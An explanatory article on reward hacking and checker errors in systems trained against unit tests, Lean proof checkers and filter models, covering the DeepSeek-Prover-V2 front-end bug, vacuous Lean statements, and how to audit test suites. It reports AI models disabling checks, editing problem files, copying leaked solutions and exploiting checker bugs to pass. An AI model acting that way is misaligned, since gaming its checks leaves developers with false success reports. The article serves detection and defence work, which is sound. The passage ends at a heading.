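# How trained AI components adapt to the fixed checkers they must pass

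## A trained component, a fixed checker and the intended task

Many AI systems pair a part that learns with a part that checks its outputs. For example, a language model writes a program and a test suite runs it; a theorem prover proposes a proof and a proof checker verifies each step; a chatbot drafts a reply and a second model approves or blocks it. Checking an output often takes much less work than producing one, and an automatic check can run millions of times without human supervision. Developers therefore use the same check both to keep bad outputs from users and to provide the training signal for the learning part.

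These jobs interfere with each other because training strengthens whatever passes, and an output can pass without being what the designers wanted. A model that began by writing ordinary, somewhat buggy programs may end up writing programs that are good mainly for passing the tests, even as its pass rate keeps rising.

The trained component is the part of the system whose behaviour changes through training or selection. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the policy. The checker accepts or rejects the component's outputs, and a fixed checker stays the same while the component trains against it. The intended task is what the designers wanted the checker to ensure, which may differ from what the checker tests.

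### Three systems

A coding model is usually trained against unit tests, each of which runs a program on one input and compares the result with a known answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI that popularised this kind of training, describes a model that answers programming-competition problems and a compiler that runs each answer against predefined test cases. The designers want a program that works on every input the problem allows, but the tests cover only some of those inputs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. MBPP has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version has about 105.

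The theorem prover works with Lean, a language in which mathematical statements and proofs are code that a small trusted program can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. A neural network proposes tactics, which are commands that each advance a proof by a step. A search procedure tries sequences of tactics, and Lean accepts or rejects the result. AlphaProof receives a small penalty for every tactic, which favours short proofs. A simpler scheme bases the reward on whether Lean accepts the whole proof, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines this with finer rewards for single tactics. In either case, the intended task is to prove the theorem that somebody had in mind.

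A generator with a filter model differs in that the checker has learned its rule from examples. DeepSeek-AI trained a safety model on 106,000 prompts, each with a response labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines, and then used the model's score as a reward for the generator. Such a model becomes a filter when a threshold is applied to its score. If its weights don't change while the generator trains, it is a fixed checker in the same sense as a test suite. However, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for mathematics and coding because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs. In reward hacking, the trained reward rises while performance on the intended task falls or stalls. For the same reason, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

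### Correct, accepted but wrong, rejected

For a given prompt, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, sort every possible output into three groups:

- correct outputs, which do the intended task and pass the checker;
- accepted errors, which pass the checker but fail the intended task (many papers call them false positives);
- rejected outputs.

If the policy produces correct outputs with probability p_G and accepted errors with probability p_H, the checker's acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H, and the share of accepted outputs that are errors is q = p_H / p. A developer can observe p during training, but estimating q requires auditing a sample of accepted outputs to see whether each one does the intended task.

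Moya and colleagues assume that the checker accepts every correct output, which simplifies their mathematics, but real checkers reject some correct outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, gives the example of a rule that compares strings of text and may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". Such wrongly rejected outputs, or false negatives, slow learning and can lower the final result, but they do not directly reward incorrect outputs.

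The designers decide what separates correct outputs from accepted errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a right final answer that rests on flawed steps. Even with the same checker, this output is correct if the designers wanted right answers but an accepted error if they wanted valid reasoning.

### From verdict to update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, and the checker automatically gives each a reward of 1 or 0. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make higher-reward outputs more probable, and the cycle repeats with new outputs from the updated policy.

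Most open reasoning models now use an update called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The earlier standard method trained an extra network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group of outputs instead. Each output gets an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than its group:

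A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the output's reward, and mean and std are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, with limits that keep each update small. When the reward comes only at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces a passing program's faulty lines as much as its good ones.

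Suppose a coding model writes eight programs for one exercise. Two are correct, one is wrong but passes the tests, and five fail. The three that pass each get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. The last column of the table shows what the same eight programs would receive if a perfect check gave the reward.

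| Programs | Reward from the tests | Advantage | Advantage under a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| 1 accepted error | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 5 rejected | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The incorrect program that the checker accepted is reinforced exactly as strongly as the correct programs. Changing the formula would not help, because its only input is the reward. For example, a later variant of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and all three accepted programs then receive +0.625.

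The problem is worse when the accepted error is the only program that passes. Its advantage is then +2.65 by the same formula, and the other seven programs all lose probability. In Zhang's main experiment, which also used groups of eight, about 12% of the groups with at least one pass were groups in which every program that passed went on to fail the extended tests. If all eight programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

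Rewarding accepted errors and correct outputs equally does not necessarily increase the errors' share of accepted outputs. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a baseline in which training makes accepted outputs more probable overall but leaves their relative proportions on each prompt unchanged. If one-third of a model's accepted outputs on a prompt were errors before training, one-third would still be errors afterward. In real training, that share can rise or fall, and equations exist for when it rises.

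Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this outcome more likely, because they had earlier trained the model on wrong answers that the checker would accept as well as on correct ones. The result still shows that a model can pass a checker almost every time while almost always failing the intended task.

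### Three ways to pass without doing the task

The hint-copying model used a blind spot, a property of the intended task that the checker does not test. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer natural example. Models read descriptions of eastbound and westbound toy trains and had to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train with a red car goes east". The checker tested only whether the proposed rule labelled each listed train correctly. Some models gave no general rule and instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check but would be useless for any new train. Weak unit tests have similar blind spots wherever they leave inputs out. Learned judges have them too, and Gupta and Joshi report judges that approve essentially empty responses.

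A checker can also apply its specification correctly when the specification misstates the task. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or a model must first write that statement. For AlphaProof, a language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Hubert and colleagues trained on these statements whether or not they matched the originals, which is sensible because a mistranslated problem still provides practice. People wrote the formal statements for AlphaProof's evaluation problems, though. For a user who wants the original theorem proved, a correct proof of a mistranslation is an error that even a more rigorous proof checker would accept. Filter models have the same weakness, since a harm that the labelling guidelines omit will pass however faithfully the filter has learned them.

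The remaining way is to alter the checker or its surroundings, which requires access that a model producing only text lacks and a coding agent often has. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one stating the problem and one checking the answer, and let them rewrite both. One trained model cheated in 96% of its answers, almost always by disabling the check. Another cheated in about 61%, always by changing the target number in the problem file to one it could reach. In the second case the specification also ends up wrong, but only because the model edited it, so the remedy is to lock the file rather than rewrite the problem.

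Copying a leaked solution is harder to classify. *Maco-RL* (2026), an account of training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports coding agents that fetched the official fix from a project's version history or copied the missing function from another directory. The copied code may be correct, but the tests don't check where it came from, so this is a blind spot if the intended task was to work the solution out. The remedy still resembles the one for tampering. The developers removed the histories and stray copies, isolated the test files, and restored them so that an agent's edits could not affect the score. Agents may keep looking for leaked solutions even after the leak is closed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier coding models on hard unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for it.

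### Adaptation or an ordinary mistake

A component has adapted to its checker when training or selection has changed it so that it more often passes without doing the task. Finding an error that the checker accepted is not enough to show this, because a bug can pass three tests by luck, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Helff and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether a model is adapting to its checker rather than to the intended task. They built a stricter check that renames all the trains and cars and then applies the model's answer again, so that a real rule still passes but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of one model, changing only which check gave the reward. With the original check, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept widening, but with the stricter check it stayed near zero. This kind of adaptation therefore has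 three signs: some outputs pass the checker but fail a reference check, meaning a stricter or more trusted check kept out of the reward; that gap grows during training; and it does not grow when the reference check gives the reward instead. The third sign is the most convincing because the comparison changes only the suspected cause.

Khalifa and colleagues also kept the true score out of training and saw a larger rise in cheating. Two of their models went from almost no cheating to peaks of 80–90%. Both had first trained on example solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. Of eight models trained without those examples, only two learned to cheat. One model never learned to cheat even after training on them.

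Zhang's coding models show the opposite pattern. Zhang trained each model on the same 250 exercises, with either the original tests or the extended ones as the reward. In the main experiment, 14.5% of passing programs failed the extended tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend. For 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of error, the untrained models' passing programs produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. These errors look like ordinary mistakes that happened to earn reward. The runs were short and the models small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about longer runs or larger models.

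A program can fail a stricter check without being wrong. When Zhang audited all 2,821 suspect programs from the main experiment, only about 48% contained code that was verifiably wrong, and many of the others had failed because of a defective test or an invalid input. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a hack as confirmed only when a submission passes the default tests, fails a strict evaluator and contains a known method of tampering. That criterion produces few false alarms but misses any method that is not on its list. The strict evaluator also reuses the default test inputs, so it failed to catch some models that hard-coded the expected answers.

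A rise in the overall share of accepted errors can also be misleading. Li and colleagues calculated that in their small arithmetic environment, pure reweighting would raise this share by almost six percentage points without changing the proportions on any prompt. The share would rise only because training raises the pass rate more on some prompts than on others, which changes how much each prompt contributes to the total. Comparing results on each prompt before and after training removes this effect.

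There is usually no earlier version of a finished commercial model to compare it with. Helff and colleagues found the train-listing shortcut in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which had this kind of training, and never in the GPT-4 family or Ministral, which by their account had not. Those models also differ in many other ways, so it is the paired training runs that make the causal explanation credible. Gui similarly argues that coding models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. This is a plausible inference from how the finished models behave, and Gui presents it as a position.

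## Establishing what a proof checker certifies

Before developers can measure a checker's errors, they have to write down what a pass is supposed to mean. Lean is a good first example because it is about the strictest checker used to train models. Even so, "Lean accepted the proof" can mean several things, depending on which part of Lean accepted it and who wrote the statement being proved.

### From the problem to the score

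*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a benchmark problem through five stages: the informal problem, the formal statement, the proof, the check by Lean's kernel, and the reported score. For example, a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and also asks when equality holds. In several releases of miniF2F, a popular collection of 488 competition-style problems, the formal statement contains only the inequality. When a prover proves the inequality, the kernel accepts the proof and the problem counts as solved in the reported score, even though the prover hasn't shown when equality holds.

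In Lean, a prover writes tactics. Lean's front end runs them, fills in details that people leave out, and builds a complete low-level proof called a proof term. The kernel, the small program at the centre of Lean, then checks that every step of the term obeys Lean's logical rules and that the term proves the formal statement. Most bugs in tactics are harmless as long as the term reaches the kernel, because the kernel rejects the faulty terms that result.

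The kernel provides a strong but narrow guarantee that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. It does not guarantee that the statement means the same as the informal problem, or that the informal problem was correct. For example, ProverBench, a collection from DeepSeek-AI, includes a problem whose source swapped two variables in the solution of an equation, an error that no improvement in the translation could repair. The guarantee also doesn't cover the score, because other software has to read the kernel's verdict and report it. In 2025, that step failed in a prominent system.

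### Proofs that never reached the kernel

DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes two ways Lean's verdicts shaped the models. In expert iteration, each round added the proofs Lean accepted to the next model's training data. A later stage used GRPO, with 32 candidate proofs per theorem and Lean's verdict as the reward.

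The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American undergraduate competition. The first version of the paper also reported, under the title "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", that the 7B model had surprisingly solved 13 problems the larger one had not, bringing the total to 62. The 7B model's proofs often used certain library results about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. Ren and colleagues took this for a useful technique that the larger model lacked, and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

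Lean users began criticizing these proofs within a day in Jiang's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's public chat. One user pointed out that both appendix proofs seemed to establish nothing of substance. The hard step in each used a tactic that searches the library for a result that would finish the current goal. When the search fails, the tactic fills the gap with a placeholder, which is an unproved assumption. Lean normally prints a warning about such placeholders, but it printed none for these proofs.

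By the next day the users had worked out why. The proofs combined the failed search with a mismatch in Lean's hierarchy of types. In version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, this combination made the front end stop before it handed the theorem to the kernel, and it also suppressed the warning. The build finished without an error, but the theorem did not exist afterward, and looking it up by name produced a message that it was unknown. A researcher who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover said that its pipeline relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should use the same method. The pipeline therefore passed these proofs because they produced no warning, although the kernel had never checked them.

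Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three such proofs, one in miniF2F and the two PutnamBench proofs from the 7B model. Users then checked the rest of the 439 published miniF2F solutions and found no others. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran a stricter checker on all 49 of the larger model's proofs, and every one passed. But when he read the proofs beside the informal problems, he noticed that two of the formal statements were much easier than they should have been. With those statements corrected, the larger model's score was 47 of 657.

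It is less clear how many of the smaller model's 13 extra solutions were invalid. A user in Jiang's thread reports that a summer 2025 revision of the paper acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. "Several" may mean fewer than 13, so some of the solutions could still be valid. The revision also describes the behaviour as absent from the larger model, but the same user found signs that the miniF2F case came from that model. The updated release no longer contained the faulty file, and the larger model's score in the matching category had dropped from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18.

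There is decent evidence that training taught the 7B model this trick. The researcher from the earlier project had not seen the search tactic in any of the previous prover's proofs. The results about cardinal numbers appeared in the new model's proofs without an obvious mathematical reason, and they cause the type mismatch that the bug requires. A model that found this combination by chance would have received the full reward for it.

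On the other hand, the trick appeared in only one of 439 miniF2F solutions, and users wondered why the model didn't use it more often, since it could "prove" almost anything this way. One suggested that training had not gone on long enough. Only the first of the previous section's three signs of adaptation is present: the proofs pass the checker and fail a stricter one. The public record doesn't include the rate of such proofs during training, or a second model trained with a better check. Adaptation looks likely for the 7B model, but a single proof is too little evidence to judge the 671B model.

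It is doubtful that reinforcement learning deserves the credit the title gives it. The unusual proofs came from the 7B model's quick mode, which writes a proof without reasoning first, and the paper presents the reinforcement learning stage mainly as an improvement to the slower reasoning mode. The quick mode learned from data collected by expert iteration, so selection by Lean may have spread the trick before reinforcement learning with GRPO began. The scores were a sign that something was wrong. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 7B model solved 23 PutnamBench problems in quick mode and 11 with reasoning, while the larger model solved 16 in quick mode and 49 with reasoning. When a small model beats a much larger one in what should be the weaker mode, there is good reason to read the proofs. Planting a few false theorems among the problems might also have exposed the bug sooner.

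### Errors in the formal statements

The two easy PutnamBench statements were not unusual. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs to check five Lean benchmarks for common hazards, covering 13 released versions and about 10,300 problems in all. Many of the hazards arise because every operation in Lean returns a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined, a convention that saves mathematicians work. In Lean, 2 divided by 0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 among the natural numbers.

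A true theorem in the benchmark FormalMath became false when it was written in Lean. The theorem compares the set of numbers a² + 1 with the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The first set is {2, 5, 10, 17, ...} and the second is {1, 2, 5, 10, ...}, so the second contains the first and has one more member. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so when b is 1, 2 or 3, the subtraction gives 0 instead of a negative number and the whole expression equals 5. The second set then lacks 1 and 2 and no longer contains the first, so no prover can prove the Lean statement.

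The audit produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings rather than errors. For each division, for instance, a checker tries to prove that the divisor cannot be zero and reports a finding if it fails. It can fail even when the divisor is never zero, if the reason is hard for the program to recognise. A language model that reviewed the warnings on ProverBench dismissed about a third of them.

A smaller group of 398 findings is mechanically certified, for example by a concrete counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, and it also has all 199 cases of an unsound axiom. An axiom in a problem file is dangerous because a prover may cite it without proof, and if the axiom is the theorem itself, citing it solves the problem. These counts are not error rates because the 13 versions overlap heavily and one defect can appear in several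 of them.

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, even a strict checker will accept a proof of any conclusion. An earlier version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, had a problem about an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with smallest period N. The formal statement required that the word not repeat under any shift smaller than N. This included a shift of zero, under which every word matches itself. No word can satisfy that hypothesis, so any conclusion follows from it. The theorem is true and the kernel is right to accept a proof of it, but the proof need not involve any reasoning about words. Logicians call such a statement vacuous. A user in Jiang's thread reports that the revised DeepSeek paper gives this problem as one that its model solved through the contradiction.

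Defects of this kind raise a prover's score, and false statements lower it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. Of two provers that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a set of 371 textbook exercises, some formal statements were weaker than the exercises. A corrected edition repairs them, and the provers in the audit had lower pass rates on that edition. Both effects can be present in one benchmark and partly cancel, so the overall score doesn't show which is larger.

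In training, an unprovable statement only wastes computing time, because every attempt gets a reward of 0, but a model can earn a reward on a vacuous statement by finding the contradiction in its hypotheses. Mistranslated problems were still useful practice for AlphaProof, but a large supply of vacuous ones might teach a model mainly to look for faulty hypotheses. Provers already find faults in formal statements unprompted. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and people noticed the mistake only when Aristotle found a trivial proof.

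### Lean's escalating checks

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, sets out a series of checks. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A model can produce such a proof without bad intentions. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, describes how a system that tries millions of things in Lean can find a bug by accident and then learn to reuse it. The result is much like the work of a patient attacker, so a check that protects only against honest mistakes is too weak.

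Lean users usually check a theorem by looking for a pair of blue marks beside it in the editor, or for a build that ends without errors or warnings. These signs normally mean that the kernel has accepted the proof, but they still appear when the theorem depends on another one whose proof is incomplete. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals this problem, because Lean records each unfinished proof as an axiom. A sound result should depend on no more than three standard axioms.

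The next tool, lean4checker, reruns the build's stored proofs through the kernel. This catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has approved, as well as programs that add theorems without the kernel's approval. It can't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. Rute gives the example of a file that redefines addition as multiplication. Lean then accepts a proof that 1 + 0 = 0 and displays the statement that way. The file passes the build, the axiom listing and lean4checker because the proof is valid under the new definition.

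The strictest check, comparator, starts from a theorem statement that the prover cannot change. A trusted person writes the theorem in one file, and the prover supplies a second file with the same theorem and a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool builds both files in a sandbox, so their code cannot alter the rest of the computer. It then checks that everything the theorem's statement refers to is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

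| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts | The false miniF2F proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor marks or clean build | Kernel approval of the theorem, in normal use | Lean's front end, the theorems it builds on, the meaning of the statement | Passed the build |
| Axiom listing | Exposes unfinished proofs and extra axioms | Lean's front end, honest libraries, the meaning of the statement | Fails, because the theorem does not exist |
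| lean4checker | A second run of the stored proofs through the kernel | Well-formed stored files, the meaning of the statement | Passes, because there is nothing to check |
| comparator | A sandbox and a comparison with a trusted statement | The trusted statement, the sandbox, the kernel | Should fail, because the theorem is missing |

The last entry in the table is an inference, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues disagree with it. They list the front-end bug among the problems that comparator does not address, because they say it operated below the level of tactics. But comparator needs to find a theorem with the right name and statement in the prover's file, and the bug prevented any such theorem from existing. This check does not depend on error messages or on what happened inside a tactic. SafeVerify, an older community tool of similar design, supports this reading. When its developer ran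 it on the false miniF2F proof, it rejected the proof because the theorem was "not found in submission". None of these sources reports running comparator itself on the proof, so it is likely but not certain that comparator would reject it too.

Comparator has its own gap when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the task is to settle a conjecture by filling in "true" or "false" and proving that the conjecture is equivalent to the answer. A solver can instead fill in the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver supplies a definition.

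The Lean Language Reference reserves comparator for high-risk settings such as proof competitions with large rewards. Reinforcement learning is arguably such a setting, since it rewards every accepted proof and involves millions of submissions. A participant in Rute's thread objected that replaying everything would be too slow inside a training loop. Rute suggested trusting a stored copy of the standard libraries and replaying only the new material, with full replays for occasional checks and final results. A much simpler check would have been enough in DeepSeek's case, because requesting the theorem's axioms would have shown that the theorem did not exist.

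### When the compiler joins the trusted code

Some proofs need a long calculation, and the kernel calculates slowly. Lean therefore offers native evaluation, which compiles the calculation into ordinary machine code, runs it and accepts the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on all the faster code that programmers have substituted for mathematical definitions in the libraries. Each substitute must agree with its definition on all inputs.

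In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, an example in which compiled code does not match its mathematical definition. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string. For a certain extreme input, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code gives the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proves that the result is empty, and native evaluation proves that it is not. From this contradiction, a few lines of Lean "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue marks in the editor, whereas Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines.

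No prover had learned to exploit this fault. Trail of Bits found it while trying out a code review method with GPT-5.6, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days of the report. The kernel was not at fault, but it had accepted a false axiom about the compiler's result. The axiom listing shows this axiom as a fourth entry beside the three standard ones.

According to the manual, one particular axiom marks native evaluation, but the Trail of Bits listing shows an axiom with a different name, which Lean had generated for that theorem. A filter that blocks known bad names could miss this axiom, but one that permits only the three standard axioms, as comparator does, would catch it. The stricter filter also rejects legitimate proofs that use native evaluation, so a developer has to decide whether rejecting them is worse than the risk of allowing native evaluation.

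### How much is left to exploit

A defender of proof checkers could reply that none of these failures was in the kernel. DeepSeek's models got past a front end, the redefined plus sign changed what the statement meant, and the string function was part of the compiled code. The kernel itself is small, and many people have inspected it. Comparator can check each proof with both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written one, so a false proof would have to get past both. Lean4Lean aims to produce a checker that is itself formally proved correct. Few other checkers in machine learning have comparable safeguards, and a model that trains against a properly connected kernel should find very little in it to exploit.

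This is a good reply to doubts about the kernel, and it gives developers a reason to send every proof to the kernel. But independent kernels differ only in how they check a proof. They all receive the same statement, so two of them would both accept the proof of the theorem about periodic words. As proof checking gets stricter, a larger share of the errors that still get accepted will be in the statements.

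### Checking the statement

Some faulty theorem statements can be detected from their proofs. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) use a vacuity check of this kind as they translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The check replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one, about which nothing is known, and tests whether the proof still compiles. A real proof should fail. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

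Only the vacuity check caught an error that is much harder to see than a shift of zero. One theorem concerned the zeros of a function in the complex plane, which the reference work lists in order of absolute value. The Lean version ordered them by real part, which is impossible for a list of all the zeros. The proof still compiled, two separate reviews by language models judged the translation faithful, and six other methods in the comparison accepted it.

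Vacuity checks flagged 12 statements in a collection from six research projects. Experts confirmed defects in four and dismissed the other eight as false alarms. A proof can also make real use of its conclusion even when the hypotheses are contradictory, so passing the check doesn't show that a statement is sound. The method still fits reinforcement learning well, because it needs a finished proof and every accepted output is one.

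Mei and Douglas combine this check with reviews by language models and with numerical tests, which evaluate both sides of a formula at sample points. On ProofNet, 14 of the 153 statements that passed the combination were wrong (9.2%), compared with 14.8% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted when judging on its own. On their own collection, the figures were 4.8% and 15.7%, but the combination flagged 45% of the correct statements.

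Someone has to check which flags are correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that a language model given their audit instructions caught 91% of the known errors in a test set, but only about a quarter of its flags were correct. They leave the final decision to human reviewers, as do Mei and Douglas, who needed two person-months to formalise about 1,000 entries even though agents did most of the work. At that pace, people can review a benchmark, but they can only sample the tens of millions of statements that AlphaProof trained on.

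Reviewers can use their time best by reading a statement together with its first accepted proof, as Tsoukalas did. A very short proof of a hard problem, or one that ignores most of the hypotheses, is a reason to recheck the statement. It also helps to ask for one concrete object that satisfies every hypothesis. The problem about periodic words also requires the smallest period to be at least 3, so a simple candidate is the word that repeats aab forever. Its smallest period is 3, and a reviewer who checked this by trying each smaller shift would soon have reached zero.

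## Measuring what tests and rule-based checkers let through

A test suite offers no guarantee comparable to the one Lean's kernel gives for proofs. Three test cases for a sorting program do not establish what the program does on a fourth. Nobody can work out from the tests alone how many of the programs that pass will be wrong, because that depends on which mistakes the model tends to make. Developers therefore have to measure a suite's errors, and they can do so before they spend anything on training.

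### From samples to error rates

The measurement starts with outputs from the trained component itself, several for each prompt, because a suite that catches every mistake a student would make can still miss a particular model's mistakes. The developers score each output twice, once with the checker and once with a reference check, such as a much larger test suite. If they treat the reference check as correct for the moment, the verdicts give two error rates, which Gupta and Joshi define as follows:

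- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of incorrect outputs that the checker accepts.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the fraction of correct outputs that the checker rejects.

Someone who sees only the accepted outputs needs a different number, the share of them that are errors. This also depends on c, the fraction of all outputs that are correct:

share of accepted errors = FPR × (1 − c) / [FPR × (1 − c) + (1 − FNR) × c]

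Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs (its FPR) and rejects 5% of correct ones (its FNR). On easy problems, where the model is right 60% of the time, about 7% of the accepted outputs are wrong. On hard problems, where the model is right 5% of the time, two-thirds of the accepted outputs are wrong, even though the checker's error rates are the same. An average over a mixed set of problems hides this difference, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is better computed separately for easy and hard prompts.

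The next step is to read the outputs on which the two checks disagree, in both directions. A disagreement only suggests an error, because the reference check makes errors too. Some outputs that both checks accept also need reading, because a shared blind spot, such as the one created when Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator reused test inputs, produces no disagreement. A small audit gives limited assurance. If 100 accepted outputs contain no errors, the true error rate among accepted outputs could still be about 3%, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of 100 would contain no errors.

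Sampling also misses rare errors. A model that cheats once in 10,000 attempts will probably look clean in a sample of 1,000, yet one successful cheat during training can earn the full reward. Sampling estimates only how often errors occur now, so the last step is to search for errors that could occur later by having a person, a program or another model try to get bad outputs past the checker.

Both kinds of result go out of date as the component changes. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs. They recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

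### What fuller tests found in code benchmarks

HumanEval is a collection of short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021. Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded its tests 80-fold in 2023. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes, by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k. When k is 1, the percentage drop is the share of passing programs that fail the larger suite, so for the worst-affected model, nearly one in five programs that had passed HumanEval failed the extra tests. About 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions also contained errors. The tests take their expected answers from these solutions, so an error in one can make a suite reject correct programs.

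On MBPP, the exercises Zhang used, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained models' programs that the extended tests rejected. Zhang's audit found that only about half of these apparent errors were real. Of every 1,000 programs that the extended tests reject, then, the original tests accept 153, of which perhaps 75 are wrong. If the other 847 are all wrong, the original tests accept 75 of 922 wrong programs, or about 8%. Mistakes in the extended tests had therefore nearly doubled the apparent error rate. In training, the original tests' errors raised the reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems.

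SWE-bench Verified sets larger tasks. The model receives a real bug report from an open-source Python project and writes a patch, and the project's tests check whether the patch fixes the bug. Rajan (2026), whose audit Gupta and Joshi summarise, used an automated attacker to search for patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed, instead of sampling such errors. The attacker succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% when it had only one attempt, and on at least 25% of the tasks in R2E-Gym, a similar collection.

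These percentages count tasks, whereas the MBPP figure counts programs. More than a quarter of the sampled SWE-bench tasks have tests that some wrong patch can pass, but this doesn't mean a quarter of passing patches are wrong. A model that makes ordinary mistakes might never write the patches the attacker found. The figure is still a lower bound on how many of these test suites a wrong patch can pass, because a more persistent attacker could only have raised it.

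Adding tests written by a language model can make a checker reject correct patches instead of accepting wrong ones. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch, the fix known to be correct. A model trained against those tests would get no reward for the right answer. Running every new test on the reference patch easily catches this defect, but it misses tests that accept only the reference patch's way of fixing the bug. Running the tests on several independently written correct patches is a better check.

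### Answer-matching rules err in the other direction

A rule that compares a final answer with an answer key rarely accepts a wrong answer. In the mathematics results that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of accepted answers are right. But the rules accept only 86–93% of right answers on average, and only 35–58% on general science questions. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The rule had most often rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. An audit of accepted outputs alone would miss such errors.

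A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and gave them to four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that the least tolerant configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most tolerant accepted 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on almost half of the rewrites. An error rate therefore applies only to a specific version and its settings, so developers need to measure the exact configuration that will give the reward.

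Xin also found that one chain of rules made a rare mistake, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. A tolerance proportional to the size of the answer would behave this way, because an error of 1 in 10,000 is small enough to pass as rounding. This checker might show no false positives on school problems with small answers, but someone who deliberately varied the size of the answers would find the fault quickly.

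### Fuzzing the checker

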